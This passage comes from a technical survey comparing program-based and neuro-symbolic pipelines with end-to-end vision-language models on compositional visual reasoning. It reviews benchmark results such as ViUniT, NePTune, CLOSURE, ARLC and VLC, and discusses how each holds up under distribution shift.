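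The two studies also measure different things. One measures agreement with the true rule across every possible input. The other examines only wrong answers, so it misses faulty programs that happened to give the right answer.

Some errors could also be attributed to either the vision model or the program. *Self Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis* (2024) gives the example of a detector that can find a "white mug" but struggles with a "microwaveable mug". Similarly, a vision model may answer "is the car blue?" correctly but fail on "is the car not blue?". The vision model makes the mistake in both cases, but a better program would have used the simpler phrase and, in the second case, handled the "not" in Python.

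A cleaner way to measure how much program errors affect results is to replace the generated programs with correct ones, changing nothing else. Kamali and Kordjamshidi did this on three sets of tasks with CLEVR images. In the first, the system has to find an object from a description, and in the third, it has to complete a pattern like those in intelligence tests.

| Task | Correct programs | Generated programs |
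|---|---|---|
| Finding a described object | 99% | 91% |
| Visual puzzles | 65% | 60% |
| Completing patterns | 99% | 80% |

Within a single system, program errors account for nearly all the mistakes on the patterns but only a small part of those on the puzzles, where even correct programs failed 35% of the time.

Faulty programs that give right answers are the more worrying kind for distribution shift, because they may fail on other images. Suppose the question is whether a cup stands to the left of a plate, and the program checks only that both are present. It will be right whenever the answer is yes, and a benchmark may contain few pictures that expose the error. *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that 33% of the programs behind correct answers were wrong. In a separate check, two experienced programmers graded 100 programs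 that had given correct answers and judged 77 fully correct. The problem resembles a reasoning shortcut, except that the rule is wrong rather than the concepts.

### Testing a program before using it

Programmers catch such faults with tests, and a language model can write those too. In *PropTest* (2024), the model first writes code that checks the properties an answer should have, such as being a colour if the question asks for one. These tests raised ViperGPT's accuracy by 6.0 points on GQA and by 8.1 points on RefCOCO+, a benchmark for locating described objects. The tests do not catch a program that returns the colour of the wrong object. *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) extends the method with hand-written test cases for logical operations such as AND and NOT.

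Panagopoulou and colleagues test the logic of the whole program. In their method, ViUniT, a language model reads the question and writes descriptions of possible images, each with the answer a correct program should give. For the cup and plate, one description might have the cup on the left (answer "yes") and another the plate on the left (answer "no"). The method selects five descriptions that cover the possible answers and differ as much as possible, and an image generator turns them into pictures. Five candidate programs then run on these pictures, and the one that passes the most tests answers the real question. The program that checks only for a cup and a plate would fail the second test. Tests worked better when the language model wrote them without seeing the candidate programs.

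The table gives average accuracy over GQA and two benchmarks that test whether a caption matches a picture.

| Method | CodeLlama-7B | CodeGemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 35.1% | 41.3% |
| Five programs, most common answer | 43.3% | 45.5% |
| Five programs, best one by unit tests | 48.7% | 50.6% |
| One program, end-to-end model if it crashes | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| One program, end-to-end model if it does badly on the tests | 51.3% | 51.8% |

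Choosing programs by unit tests raised accuracy by 11.4 points on average, but slightly more than half of that gain comes from having five programs and taking a vote. Results were best when an end-to-end model answered in place of programs that did badly on the tests.

The number of wrong programs that still gave right answers fell from 23 to 14 in 100. This measure is more useful here than accuracy alone, which doesn't show whether the programs improved. The drop suggests fewer unexpected errors on new images, although none of the three benchmarks compares familiar images with shifted ones.

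Human judges found 75% of the tests correct, and the problem they reported most often was an object missing from the generated picture. A correct program can also fail a test because it runs its usual vision models on the test pictures, and the detector may miss an object.

Test results can also help improve the program generator. When the language model rewrote a failed program using the test results, accuracy was about 7.5 points higher than when it had only error messages. Using test scores as the training reward gave results 1.3 points better than rewarding correct answers, even though test scores require no labelled answers. One likely reason is that rewarding correct answers also encourages faulty programs that happen to give the right answer.

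Testing a program is more worthwhile when it will run many times. *VisualCoding* (2026) describes a system that compares versions of a program on training examples, keeps the one that works and runs it on new inputs instead of writing code for each one.

### Passing on uncertain replies

Even a well-tested program cannot recover from a wrong reply by a vision model, as *Visual Program Distillation* (2024) points out. Wan and colleagues therefore keep the probabilities while a VisProg program runs. Instead of using only the best box from the detector, they consider all the candidates:

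P(reply) = sum over boxes k of P(box k) × P(reply | box k)

They then combine the outputs according to the program's logic. As in DeepProbLog, this allows the vision models to be trained on final answers alone.

With BLIP as the vision model, this kind of training raised VisProg's accuracy by 3.7 points on GQA, 7.6 on a benchmark of statements about pairs of photographs, and 20.0 on Open Images, another set of questions about photographs. These gains come from retraining BLIP on each benchmark, so they don't show how much the probabilities would help without training.

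In a further experiment that does involve a distribution shift, Wan and colleagues trained InternVL1.5, a small VLM, on GQA and tested it on Open Images, both on its own and inside VisProg.

| System | GQA | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| VLM alone, before training | 63.2% | 41.0% |
| VLM alone, trained on GQA | 64.6% | 42.7% |
| VisProg, before training | 56.3% | 40.6% |
| VisProg, trained on GQA | 58.0% | 44.7% |

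On GQA, the same VLM scored almost seven points lower when the task was split into steps. On Open Images, the trained pipeline was two points ahead. Wan and colleagues suggest that crops and short questions differ less between datasets than whole images and full questions do. This is plausible, but a two-point lead on one benchmark is weak evidence for it.

Kamali and Kordjamshidi's NePTune uses uncertain replies without any training. A detector first proposes boxes. For each box, the system sends the VLM a simple yes-or-no question, such as whether the object is brown, and computes a score from the VLM's raw scores for the two words:

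score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

The generated program combines these scores using fuzzy logic. AND takes the lower of two scores, OR takes the higher, and NOT subtracts the score from 1. An object with 0.9 for "brown" and 0.6 for "dog" gets 0.6 for "brown dog", and the highest "brown dog" score of any object in the image becomes the score for "there is a brown dog".

This is quick to compute, but the results aren't true probabilities. If the two concepts were independent, the probability of a brown dog would be 0.54. Counting adds up the scores, so ten objects that each score 0.1 for "red cube" count as one red cube.

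On CLEVR, NePTune raised the accuracy of InternVL2.5-8B from 90.3% to 92.7%. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 87.1% on counting but fell from 98.6% to 91.9% on comparing attributes. With Qwen2-VL-7B, overall accuracy fell from 93.6% to 82.6%, because Qwen2-VL-7B was less reliable on the simple questions NePTune depends on, especially whether two objects are the same size. This suggests that a VLM can answer full questions well but recognise individual concepts poorly.

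NePTune's most striking result is on Ref-GTA, where the task is to locate a person in a video game scene from a description. The VLM InternVL2.5-8B found the right object in 76.1% of cases on a benchmark of photographs, but its accuracy on Ref-GTA was 6.95%. NePTune reached 69.7% with the same VLM. ViperGPT scored 1.4%, so using a program does not by itself make a system robust to this shift.

The gap between the VLM's 6.95% and NePTune's 69.7% probably exaggerates the benefit of explicit reasoning. NePTune only has to choose among boxes from a separate detector, whereas the VLM has to produce the location itself, and its score is low enough to suggest trouble with that step. Florence-2, an end-to-end model specialised in such tasks, reached 58.7%. The fine-tuning results are more convincing because they compare gains from the same data. After training on 1,000 examples, a one-billion-parameter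 version of InternVL2.5 scored 69.9% inside NePTune and 32.6% on its own.

### Searching for a rule that fits examples

Some tasks provide only images that satisfy an unknown rule and images that don't, with no question to translate. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) finds the rule by search. A VLM first proposes relevant objects, properties and actions from the images. A grammar then defines the possible programs, which are built from these terms and from functions for checking, counting and combining them. Every program in the grammar runs without syntax errors.

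The search tries the words with the highest weights first. A word's weight is the share of positive images that contain it, multiplied by the share of its appearances that are in positive images. A word that appears in all six positive images and three negative ones gets 1 × 6/9, or 0.67. After ten seconds, the system picks the program that classifies the most examples correctly and uses the weights to break ties. In one task, the VLM alone proposed the rule that the images contain candles, but a negative image also contained candles. The search found the more specific rule "a birthday cake and candles".

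Wüst and colleagues tested five VLMs on five datasets, with 12 or 20 example images per task. The search raised each VLM's average accuracy across the datasets by 5.5 to 13.5 points, but lowered accuracy in five of the 25 combinations of VLM and dataset, by up to 7.8 points. The gains were largest on CLEVR-Hans3, the benchmark with deliberate false clues, where the VLMs scored 46% to 50% alone, which is chance level, and 66% to 86% with the search.

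The search method also performed about as well as models that reason at length in text. GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 78.5% on COCOLogic, a set of logical rules about photographs, and 65.0% on CLEVR-Hans3. With the search, a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning scored 81.8% and 68.3%, and used less than a sixth of the tokens on COCOLogic. These are single runs on 13 tasks, so a lead of about three points could be chance. Qwen3-VL's reasoning version beat the search on COCOLogic, 81.8% to 78.8%.

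A rule that fits every example can still be wrong. For "carrying a surfboard", one search with 20 images returned the rule "holding" something, which fitted 96% of them. With 100 images, it found a rule that included the surfboard. The VLMs alone did not improve with more images. When examples are mislabelled, the search finds an exact rule that fits the wrong labels too. On a dataset with many labelling errors, the vaguer rules that VLMs wrote in words sometimes did better.

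Because the rule is explicit, a person can correct it. When Wüst and colleagues read the programs for CLEVR-Hans3, they found that some relied on the colours red and gold, which were false clues in the example images. They deleted both words from the vocabulary, and Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose by 13.3 points. With InternVL3, the programs seldom used size because the VLM often left it out of its descriptions. Adding a function to query each object's size raised accuracy to 96%.

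## Neural networks as the reasoning step

A rule executor gives the right answer whenever both the concepts and the rule are right. Some systems keep the division into steps but let a neural network, called a black-box reasoner, do the work after recognition. Nobody has to write formal rules for such a system, and the network can use details that a list of concepts leaves out. However, it can give a wrong answer even when every concept is correct. Let c be strict concept accuracy, and let r be the share of correctly recognised images that the reasoner then answers correctly. Then

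task accuracy ≥ c × r

With a correct, exact rule, r is always 1, but a network's r has to be measured and may fall along with c on new data. If both are 90%, the guarantee is only 81%.

### Modules and descriptions

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, proposed building a new network for each question out of small trained modules. "Where is the dog?" shares parts with "what color is the dog?" and "where is the cat?", so a module that finds dogs should be useful in many questions. *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes the main modules. Find marks the relevant region of the image, and Transform moves the mark elsewhere. Describe predicts an answer from the image and the marked region. Measure uses only the mark to decide whether something is present or how many there are. To name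 the dog's colour, the network runs Find for "dog" and then Describe for "colour".

In the original design, a language parser chose the modules. Later versions also learned to generate the program, using reinforcement learning (*Visual question answering*, 2025). The program is explicit in both cases, but the modules pass numbers to one another rather than a readable list of concepts. Training adjusts the modules jointly to get the final answers right.

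*Prism* (2024) uses ordinary text instead: a VLM describes the image, and a language model answers the question from the description. The instruction to the VLM can be generic, or the language model can write it after reading the question, so that the description covers what matters. Users can replace either model without changing the other. Text can express things that nobody thought to list as concepts, but the description may omit a detail the question depends on, and the language model may reason badly even from a perfect description.

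### New combinations of familiar phrases

Neural module networks were invented to recombine familiar steps, so they should be good at it. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested this with systems trained on CLEVR, keeping the images the same and changing only the questions. CLEVR questions pick out objects by position ("left of the ball") or by a shared property ("the same size as the brown cube"), but the shared-property phrases occur in fewer kinds of question. The seven CLOSURE tests, each with 3,600 questions, use these phrases in places where they never occur in CLEVR.

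The table gives a typical question for each test and the accuracy of four systems. MAC is an end-to-end network that attends to the image in several steps. The last two columns show module networks that received the correct program.

| Typical question | NS-VQA | MAC | Original modules | Vector modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cube the same size as the ball behind the cylinder? | 98.3% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
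| Is there a ball left of the cube that matches the cylinder's colour? | 97.3% | 76.8% | 79.3% | 98.7% |
| One ball is the same size as the red cube; is it the same colour as the cylinder? | 96.1% | 65.3% | 90.7% | 98.5% |
| The same, but comparing it with the cylinder behind the block | 95.4% | 66.2% | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| How many things are cubes or balls the same size as the red cylinder? | 69.5% | 75.2% | 44.8% | 91.5% |
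| How many things are cubes left of the ball or cylinders the same colour as the block? | 50.4% | 70.4% | 47.9% | 88.6% |
| What colour is the thing behind the cube and the same size as the ball? | 33.3% | 63.7% | 64.9% | 86.3% |
| Average | 77.2% | 73.8% | 73.8% | 94.4% |

NS-VQA's program generator was its only learned part in this experiment, so all its errors came from wrong programs. NS-VQA answered all of the most similar CLEVR questions correctly. On CLOSURE, it did well on four of the tests but often failed when a shared-property phrase followed "and" or "or". Its results also varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points on the simpler "or" test. On average, the pipeline with an exact executor was only about three points ahead of the end-to-end network.

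These generators were small networks trained only on CLEVR. Large language models have largely replaced them, so CLOSURE's findings about the modules remain more relevant than its findings about the generators.

### What passes between modules

The original modules failed even when Bahdanau and colleagues supplied the correct program. On the simpler "or" test they scored 44.8%, compared with 94.4% on similar CLEVR questions. Each step of such a network computes

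h_i = M_i(h_left, h_right)

where M_i is the module for step i, and h_left and h_right are the outputs of the steps it depends on. In the original version, every output is a tensor, a grid that holds a long list of numbers for each position in the image. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this interface carried too much. A module can come to rely on incidental details in the output of whichever modules usually precede it. In CLEVR, the "or" module never receives the output of a "same size" module, so it has no practice with whatever that output looks like.

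Their vector version keeps only the largest value of each feature across all positions, which reduces the grid to one list of numbers. Because this discards most information about location, every module also receives the image features directly. The modules share one set of image filters and differ only in how they scale and shift the results. With correct programs, the vector modules did about as well on six of the tests as on similar CLEVR questions. The exception was the "and" test, where they scored 86.3%, compared with 98.1% on similar CLEVR questions.

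The new version differs from the old one in several ways, so Bahdanau and colleagues tested some of the changes separately. They gave the original modules access to the image, and they built modules with shared filters that still passed on full tensors. Neither variant generalised as well as the new version, which suggests that the narrower interface was essential. A rule executor's interface is even narrower, because it receives only named symbols. Counter-evidence comes from an earlier, simpler test by some of the same researchers, in which the original modules generalised perfectly when connected in a tree. The researchers could not explain the difference.

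Adding 36 questions from each test to the training data fixed most of the failures. NS-VQA reached 100% on all seven tests when these questions came with programs. With answers only, it had to search for the programs, and it reached at least 99.5% on six tests but only 51.2% on the "and" test, because the search never tried the right program. MAC improved from 63.7% to 93.0% on the "and" test but stayed below 84% on both comparison tests. The program-based systems thus either learned a new combination almost completely or failed to learn it, while the end-to-end network nearly always improved, but often only partly.

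### Number puzzles with perfect perception

*Towards Learning to Reason* (Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) measured r directly by giving language models the correct symbols. It used Raven's progressive matrices, an intelligence test in which each puzzle is a grid of three rows of panels with the last panel missing. The solver works out the pattern and chooses the missing panel from eight candidates. In the paper's version, each panel contains one object, and numbers stand for its shape, size and colour. One puzzle has the colours 8, 2, 6 in the first row and 1, 0, 1 in the second. The third number is the first minus the second, so a row that begins 8, 7 must end in 1.

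GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers presented the symbols, even though the information about the grid was the same each time. It solved 56.0% of 500 puzzles when it received all the attributes together and chose a panel itself. It solved 91.4% when it predicted each attribute separately and a program picked the closest panel, and 93.2% with a majority vote over seven attempts. A rule executor would have given the same answer for any arrangement of the symbols that a parser could read.

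Most of the remaining errors involved the arithmetic rule, which uses addition and subtraction. When asked about each attribute separately, GPT-4 predicted 73.6% of values correctly under this rule and at least 99.5% under the other three (a constant value, a steady rise or fall, and a fixed set of values in changing order).

Hersche and colleagues compared the language models with ARLC, a small rule learner that represents every number v as a long vector z(v). An operation on these vectors does the work of addition:

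z(a) ⊗ z(b) = z(a + b)

A corresponding operation subtracts. ARLC's rules are combinations of these operations. It can learn from examples which panels to combine, or a researcher can set the combinations by hand. It can handle larger numbers without retraining if given vectors for them. The team then made the puzzles harder by lengthening each row to ten panels and widening the range of values. The table shows accuracy on the arithmetic rule alone.

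| Puzzles | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4 | ARLC, learned rules | ARLC, hand-set rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 73.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Ten panels, range 50 | 1.5% | 30.4% | 81.6% | 99.8% |
| Ten panels, range 100 | 2.6% | 25.1% | 78.8% | 100.0% |
| Ten panels, range 1,000 | 0.4% | 8.4% | 61.6% | 99.5% |

At the widest range, GPT-4 failed almost completely at arithmetic but still solved 76.6% of whole puzzles, because the other rules were easy and it had eight panels to choose from. Task accuracy alone would not have revealed the arithmetic failure.

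The two versions of ARLC use the same vectors and operations, so the learned rules account for their difference at the widest range. Learning made the reasoning step fragile even in a system built for this kind of puzzle. In a later revision of the study, however, the learned version reached 97.9% at the widest range after training on a more varied set.

The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage, because the prompt told them to return only the missing numbers, so they had to add as many as nine numbers without writing out the steps. ARLC was designed for these puzzles, and its hand-set version didn't have to learn the rules. On the original puzzles, a specially trained neural network did as well as any version of ARLC, scoring 99.9%.

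### Learning to deduce in several steps

Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, asked whether a network that recognises symbols well will also reason well with them. They used images of Sudoku and similar number grids. They extended Logic Tensor Networks, the fuzzy-logic system from the experiments on reasoning shortcuts, to reason in several steps. The extended system keeps a table with the probability of each digit in each cell. At every step it measures how badly the table violates the rules, adjusts the probabilities to reduce the violation, and makes them more definite. A small network controls when it stops.

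This version and an ordinary Logic Tensor Network, which learned to go from image to solution in one step, both recognised about 95% of the training digits.

| What was new in the test | One step | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9, after training on 0 to 4 | 8% | 62% |
| Arithmetic constraints, after training on "all different" | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles, after training on easier ones | 4% | 36% |

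Both systems misidentified almost all of the unfamiliar digits. The multi-step system could still apply the "all different" rule because its recogniser placed different digits far apart in its internal representation. The same-shape rule can work on unknown shapes for a similar reason.

Shahid and Rothe conclude that a system must learn to reason, not only to recognise symbols. This is true of learned reasoners, but their one-step network did not combine a recogniser with an exact solver. A conventional Sudoku program solves hard puzzles as reliably as easy ones once it has the right digits, so their results don't show that a pipeline with an exact solver needs a learned reasoning step.

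Their strangest finding is that a third version, which received correct symbols instead of images, did worse than the full system. It scored 0.45 on constraint satisfaction, compared with 0.76, and solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50. More accurate input can't make an exact executor do worse. Shahid and Rothe suggest that noisy input during training teaches a more general way of reasoning, but they did not test this explanation.

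### Rules in the text, facts in the picture

In practice, a rule is often given in text, and an image supplies some of the facts. *MuSLR* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,093 questions of this kind. In one example, the text says that vehicles may go straight only if the road ahead is open, and the image shows a "road closed" sign. Each question takes two to nine logical steps to answer. Of the seven VLMs tested, GPT-4.1 scored highest with 46.8%, just ahead of the much smaller InternVL3-8B with 45.2%. The questions offer three or four answers, so guessing would score 25% to 33%.

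Xu and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 14 percentage points with LogiCAM, a procedure that splits the work among several calls to the same model. One call selects the relevant rule and the matching part of the image. Another decides whether formal logic is enough or the step needs common sense, and a third draws a conclusion. The cycle repeats until the question is answered. GPT-4.1 still does all the reasoning, and its accuracy falls as reasoning chains get longer, from 71.9% for the shortest to 54.6% for those with eight or nine steps.

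An exact rule executor would not lose accuracy just because a deduction is long, but it might not have helped much here. In a sample of GPT-4.1's errors, Xu and colleagues attributed only 9% to misapplied logical rules and 74% to a failure to connect the image with the text. For instance, the model has to use an image of a lizard on grass to decide whether a condition about being "not on the grass" is met. A rule executor can apply its rules only after a person or another system has made that connection. Xu and colleagues chose not to use a theorem prover because turning an image into text loses information. They did not compare LogiCAM with a pipeline that uses one, so the size of that loss is unknown.

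### When perception is the bigger problem

If perception causes most of the errors, replacing a network's reasoning with exact rules can't help much. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that perception does cause most of the errors on puzzles in the style of ARC, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They had a VLM describe each image separately, so that no description could give away the pattern, and then solve the puzzle with the descriptions added.

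| Puzzles | Model | Answering directly | Describing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (small coloured grids) | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO (line drawings) | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE (which objects switch on a light) | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model than GPT-4o, rose to 82.5% when it reasoned with descriptions written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone scored 93.0%, so better perception closed most of the gap between the two models. Unlike Prism, this method also gives the reasoning model the images, so it isn't a strict test of reasoning from text.

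The researchers also read the models' written reasoning and traced about 80% of failures to perception. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so an answer with both a misread image and a bad inference counted as a perception error. This probably hides some reasoning errors. When the models described the images first, there were fewer failures overall across the three samples, but the number attributed to reasoning doubled from 17 to 34, since a reasoning error was counted only if the model had seen the puzzle correctly.

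Vaishnav and Tammet (2026), in *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, removed perception altogether by giving language models the programs that generate Bongard-LOGO drawings instead of the drawings themselves. A Bongard-LOGO puzzle has six drawings that follow a hidden rule, six that don't, and one more to classify. Each drawing has its own short program, with instructions such as "draw a line, then turn left by 120 degrees".

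| Input | Free-form strokes | Basic shapes | Human-designed shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.2% | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| Programs, average of 12 language models | 78.1% | 68.8% | 61.0% |

Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, had the best result, scoring 96.2% on free-form strokes, compared with 50% for chance. This is strong evidence that a network can reason well over symbols, at least for one kind of puzzle. But no recogniser produced these symbols, so the result is an upper limit on what a real pipeline with the same reasoner could achieve.

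The comparison between the two rows also overstates the benefit of symbols, because the rows come from different models. Four of the models Vaishnav and Tammet tested can read both images and text. Given only images, they averaged 62.6% on free-form strokes and 57.1% on basic shapes. Given the programs and a picture of the drawing to classify, they averaged 62.4% and 55.3%. Symbols therefore brought no gain on these puzzles in the one comparison that uses the same models.

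Another check suggests that the models did not always use the intended rule. When the researchers shuffled the twelve examples between the two groups, average accuracy on free-form strokes fell only from 78.1% to 70.6%, even though the grouping no longer carried reliable information about the rule. Vaishnav and Tammet point out that the shuffled groups may still fit other patterns by chance. A simpler possible explanation is that a drawing that resembles many of the examples is more likely to follow the rule, whichever group those examples are in. The models did depend on stroke order, since scrambling it in the drawing to be classified reduced accuracy to 58.0%.

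### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which removes one of GPT-4's disadvantages in the matrix puzzles. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025), from the group that developed ARLC, tested such models. The models still had some trouble finding and applying arithmetic rules, but less than GPT-4 and Llama-3 did.

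The researchers also simulated an imperfect recogniser by adding irrelevant attributes to the puzzles and replacing definite values with probabilities spread over several values. These changes made the language models considerably less accurate. This matters for pipelines because real recognisers often output irrelevant attributes and uncertain values. ARLC can represent such uncertainty by adding up the vectors for the possible values, each weighted by its probability, and a compiled circuit can compute the exact probability of each answer.

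These reasoning models therefore still had trouble with arithmetic, though less than before, and were still sensitive to uncertain or irrelevant input. Difficulty with unfamiliar abstract rules seems to depend more on the task. Phi-4-Reasoning nearly solved the free-form Bongard puzzles, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning came within about three points of Wüst and colleagues' program search. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the arithmetic errors may already be gone, and a model that can write and run code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself.

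## A controlled test with fixed rules and changing images

Many comparisons between pipelines and end-to-end models change the images, questions and underlying models at once, which makes it hard to tell why one system did better. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by keeping the rule and the VLM the same while varying the images. They compared five ways of getting from an image to an answer.

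### Five systems and three rules

The three rules are adding two handwritten numbers, taking the XOR of a row of handwritten 0s and 1s, and checking that objects of the same shape have the same colour. For each rule, the researchers used the rsbench generators to make three datasets, with three, five or seven objects per image. For addition, each number has three, five or seven digits, so the images contain six, ten or fourteen digits. There were 10,000 training images and 3,000 test images. All training used the images with the fewest objects, so images with more objects are out of distribution.

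All five systems use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight VLM from January 2025. In direct answering, the VLM receives the image, the rule in words and five examples, and answers. End-to-end fine-tuning trains the VLM to output the right answer. In Prism, the VLM lists the concepts and a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, applies the rule. In ViperGPT, GPT-4o writes a Python program that calls a detector to find the objects and the VLM to identify each one. In Chen and colleagues' system, VLC (Vision-Language Circuit), the VLM lists the concepts and a compiled circuit applies the rule. Prism and VLC get their concepts from the same VLM with the same kind of prompt, so they differ only in how they apply the rule.

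The table shows task accuracy in per cent.

| Rule and number of objects | Direct answering | Fine-tuned on answers | Prism | ViperGPT | VLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 3 digits | 26.99 | 79.65 | 50.22 | 19.71 | 54.62 |
| Addition, 5 digits | 6.95 | 2.53 | 46.21 | 1.92 | 57.79 |
| Addition, 7 digits | 1.85 | 1.35 | 30.69 | 0.04 | 52.06 |
| XOR, 3 digits | 71.73 | 99.83 | 51.06 | 85.66 | 97.37 |
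| XOR, 5 digits | 49.51 | 46.55 | 50.19 | 45.36 | 72.78 |
| XOR, 7 digits | 50.05 | 51.95 | 50.53 | 42.74 | 60.31 |
| Shape and colour, 3 objects | 65.05 | 99.97 | 58.30 | 96.56 | 95.97 |
| Shape and colour, 5 objects | 62.11 | 64.28 | 55.06 | 91.18 | 89.97 |
| Shape and colour, 7 objects | 66.60 | 57.76 | 56.35 | 84.70 | 92.21 |

The fine-tuned VLM was the most accurate system on the small images for every rule. On the larger images, VLC came first in five of the six tests. Its lead on seven-digit XOR is not very impressive, because guessing scores about 50% and VLC fell from 97.37% to 60.31%. The fine-tuned VLM fell from 99.83% to 51.95%.

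### Why fine-tuning on answers did not carry over

A network can score highly on three-digit XOR without learning the XOR rule. Three binary digits can form only eight different rows, and each appears about 1,250 times in 10,000 training images, so the network can memorise the eight answers. It can do almost the same with the coloured shapes, because three objects with three possible shapes and three possible colours allow 729 arrangements, with about fourteen training images for each. The memorised answers do not help with longer rows or larger scenes.

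Addition is different because there are a million pairs of three-digit numbers, and the training images cover at most 1% of them. The VLM's 79.65% accuracy on new pairs means it had learned to add three-digit numbers in some way. But the largest possible sum in training was 1,998, and the VLM did worse than the untuned version on longer numbers.

Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may pick up statistical features of the training data instead of the rule. The training data are probably partly to blame, because every training image had the same number of objects and nothing indicated that the number could vary. Hersche and colleagues' rule learner handled unfamiliar numbers much better when it trained on more varied puzzles, but none of the five systems here trained on a mixture of sizes.

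XOR may also be an unusually hard rule for this kind of network. *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses a visual version of the same task, called Visual Parity. It notes that transformer-based language models can't extend such tasks to longer inputs, because the tasks require keeping a running result, but that the models can handle longer inputs when they only have to look something up. Most VLMs also process the whole image in a single pass, without moving from one digit to the next. This fits the results for direct answering, which was at chance on five and seven digits even though it involved no fine-tuning that could explain the failure.

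### Prism: a reasoner that can add

On addition, Prism was much more accurate than direct answering. Prism and VLC recognise all the concepts in about the same share of images, so dividing Prism's task accuracy by VLC's concept accuracy gives a rough estimate of r, the share of correctly recognised images that the reasoner then answers correctly. The estimate is 92% for three-digit numbers, 80% for five digits and 59% for seven. The same calculation for direct answering gives 50%, 12% and 4%. A language model of similar size was therefore much better at adding numbers it received as text than the VLM was at adding numbers in a picture, but its arithmetic still got worse as the numbers got longer, which can't happen with a circuit.

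Prism performed at chance on XOR for every row length, although the VLM read all three digits correctly in 97% of the shortest rows. On the shape-colour rule, Prism did worse than direct answering.

The language model was told to output only the answer, without explanations, which probably explains much of this. It had to do all the work before its first word, whereas writing out intermediate results would have allowed it to combine the digits two at a time, as the circuit does. Direct answering seems to have been limited in the same way. It can't have written much reasoning on three-digit addition, because it took about as long as VLC, whose VLM only writes out two numbers. These scores are therefore weak evidence of what the same models could do if they reasoned step by step.

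### ViperGPT: correct programs, unreliable detection

ViperGPT's programs for the three-object images were correct, so it applied the rules as exactly as a circuit would. Its errors came from recognition. The detector failed to separate the digits in the addition task. It worked well on the shape-colour rule, where ViperGPT was about one point ahead of VLC with three and five objects but 7.5 points behind with seven.

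ViperGPT's failures came from the black-box components that process the image, so the comparison mostly shows that VLC had the better recogniser for these images. Chen and colleagues present ViperGPT as an example of how unreliable black-box components for reasoning can be, but the result isn't evidence that a circuit reasons better than a correct Python program.

The XOR results are harder to explain. ViperGPT's accuracy of 85.66% on three digits corresponds to misreading about 5% of digits. At that rate, the XOR formula predicts 78% for five digits and 73% for seven, but ViperGPT scored 45% and 43%. Something else must have gone wrong on the longer rows, perhaps in the detector or in the longer program. Scores this far below 50% suggest that some runs ended without a usable answer. For example, the program GPT-4o wrote for three digits stops with an error if the VLM's reply is anything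 other than 0 or 1.

### VLC: as good as its recogniser

Since the circuit makes no mistakes, all of VLC's errors come from recognition. VLC scored 60.31% on seven-digit XOR, close to the 61% that the XOR formula predicts from a concept accuracy of 48.76%. It was right on the 49% of rows where it read every digit correctly, and on about 12% more where an even number of misreadings cancelled out.

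VLC hardly declined on addition, but it started low. The VLM misread at least one digit in nearly half of the three-digit images, which left VLC 25 points behind the fine-tuned end-to-end model on three-digit addition. A user who expected only three-digit numbers would have had good reason to prefer the end-to-end model to the untuned pipeline.

The shape-colour results show that task accuracy can be misleading. When the number of objects rose from five to seven, the share of images with every shape and colour right fell from 72.97% to 62.43%, yet task accuracy rose from 89.97% to 92.21%, probably because fewer of the misreadings changed the answer.

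### Fine-tuning on concepts instead

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the VLM on the small images again, this time to name the concepts, and used it as VLC's recogniser. The next table compares the results, in per cent, with those from fine-tuning on answers.

| Rule and number of objects | Every concept right, untuned | Every concept right, tuned on concepts | Task accuracy, VLC tuned on concepts | Task accuracy, VLM tuned on answers |
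|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 3 digits | 54.49 | 86.46 | 86.46 | 79.65 |
| Addition, 5 digits | 57.76 | 68.32 | 68.32 | 2.53 |
| Addition, 7 digits | 52.06 | 53.07 | 53.07 | 1.35 |
| XOR, 3 digits | 97.10 | 99.80 | 99.80 | 99.83 |
| XOR, 5 digits | 64.50 | 88.39 | 90.54 | 46.55 |
| XOR, 7 digits | 48.76 | 74.90 | 83.77 | 51.95 |
| Shape and colour, 3 objects | 91.49 | 99.97 | 100.00 | 99.97 |
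| Shape and colour, 5 objects | 72.97 | 96.50 | 99.22 | 64.28 |
| Shape and colour, 7 objects | 62.43 | 85.75 | 97.37 | 57.76 |

This is the fairest comparison in the study, because both systems adapted to the same images. Averaged over the three rules, the tuned pipeline went from 95% on the smallest images to 78% on the largest, and the tuned end-to-end model from 93% to 37%. The pipeline gave up almost nothing on familiar images in return. (The figure of 86.46% for three-digit addition comes from the study's table on concept fine-tuning. Its table on changes in appearance gives 84.46% for what seems to be the same test. Either figure is higher than the end-to-end model's 79.65%.)

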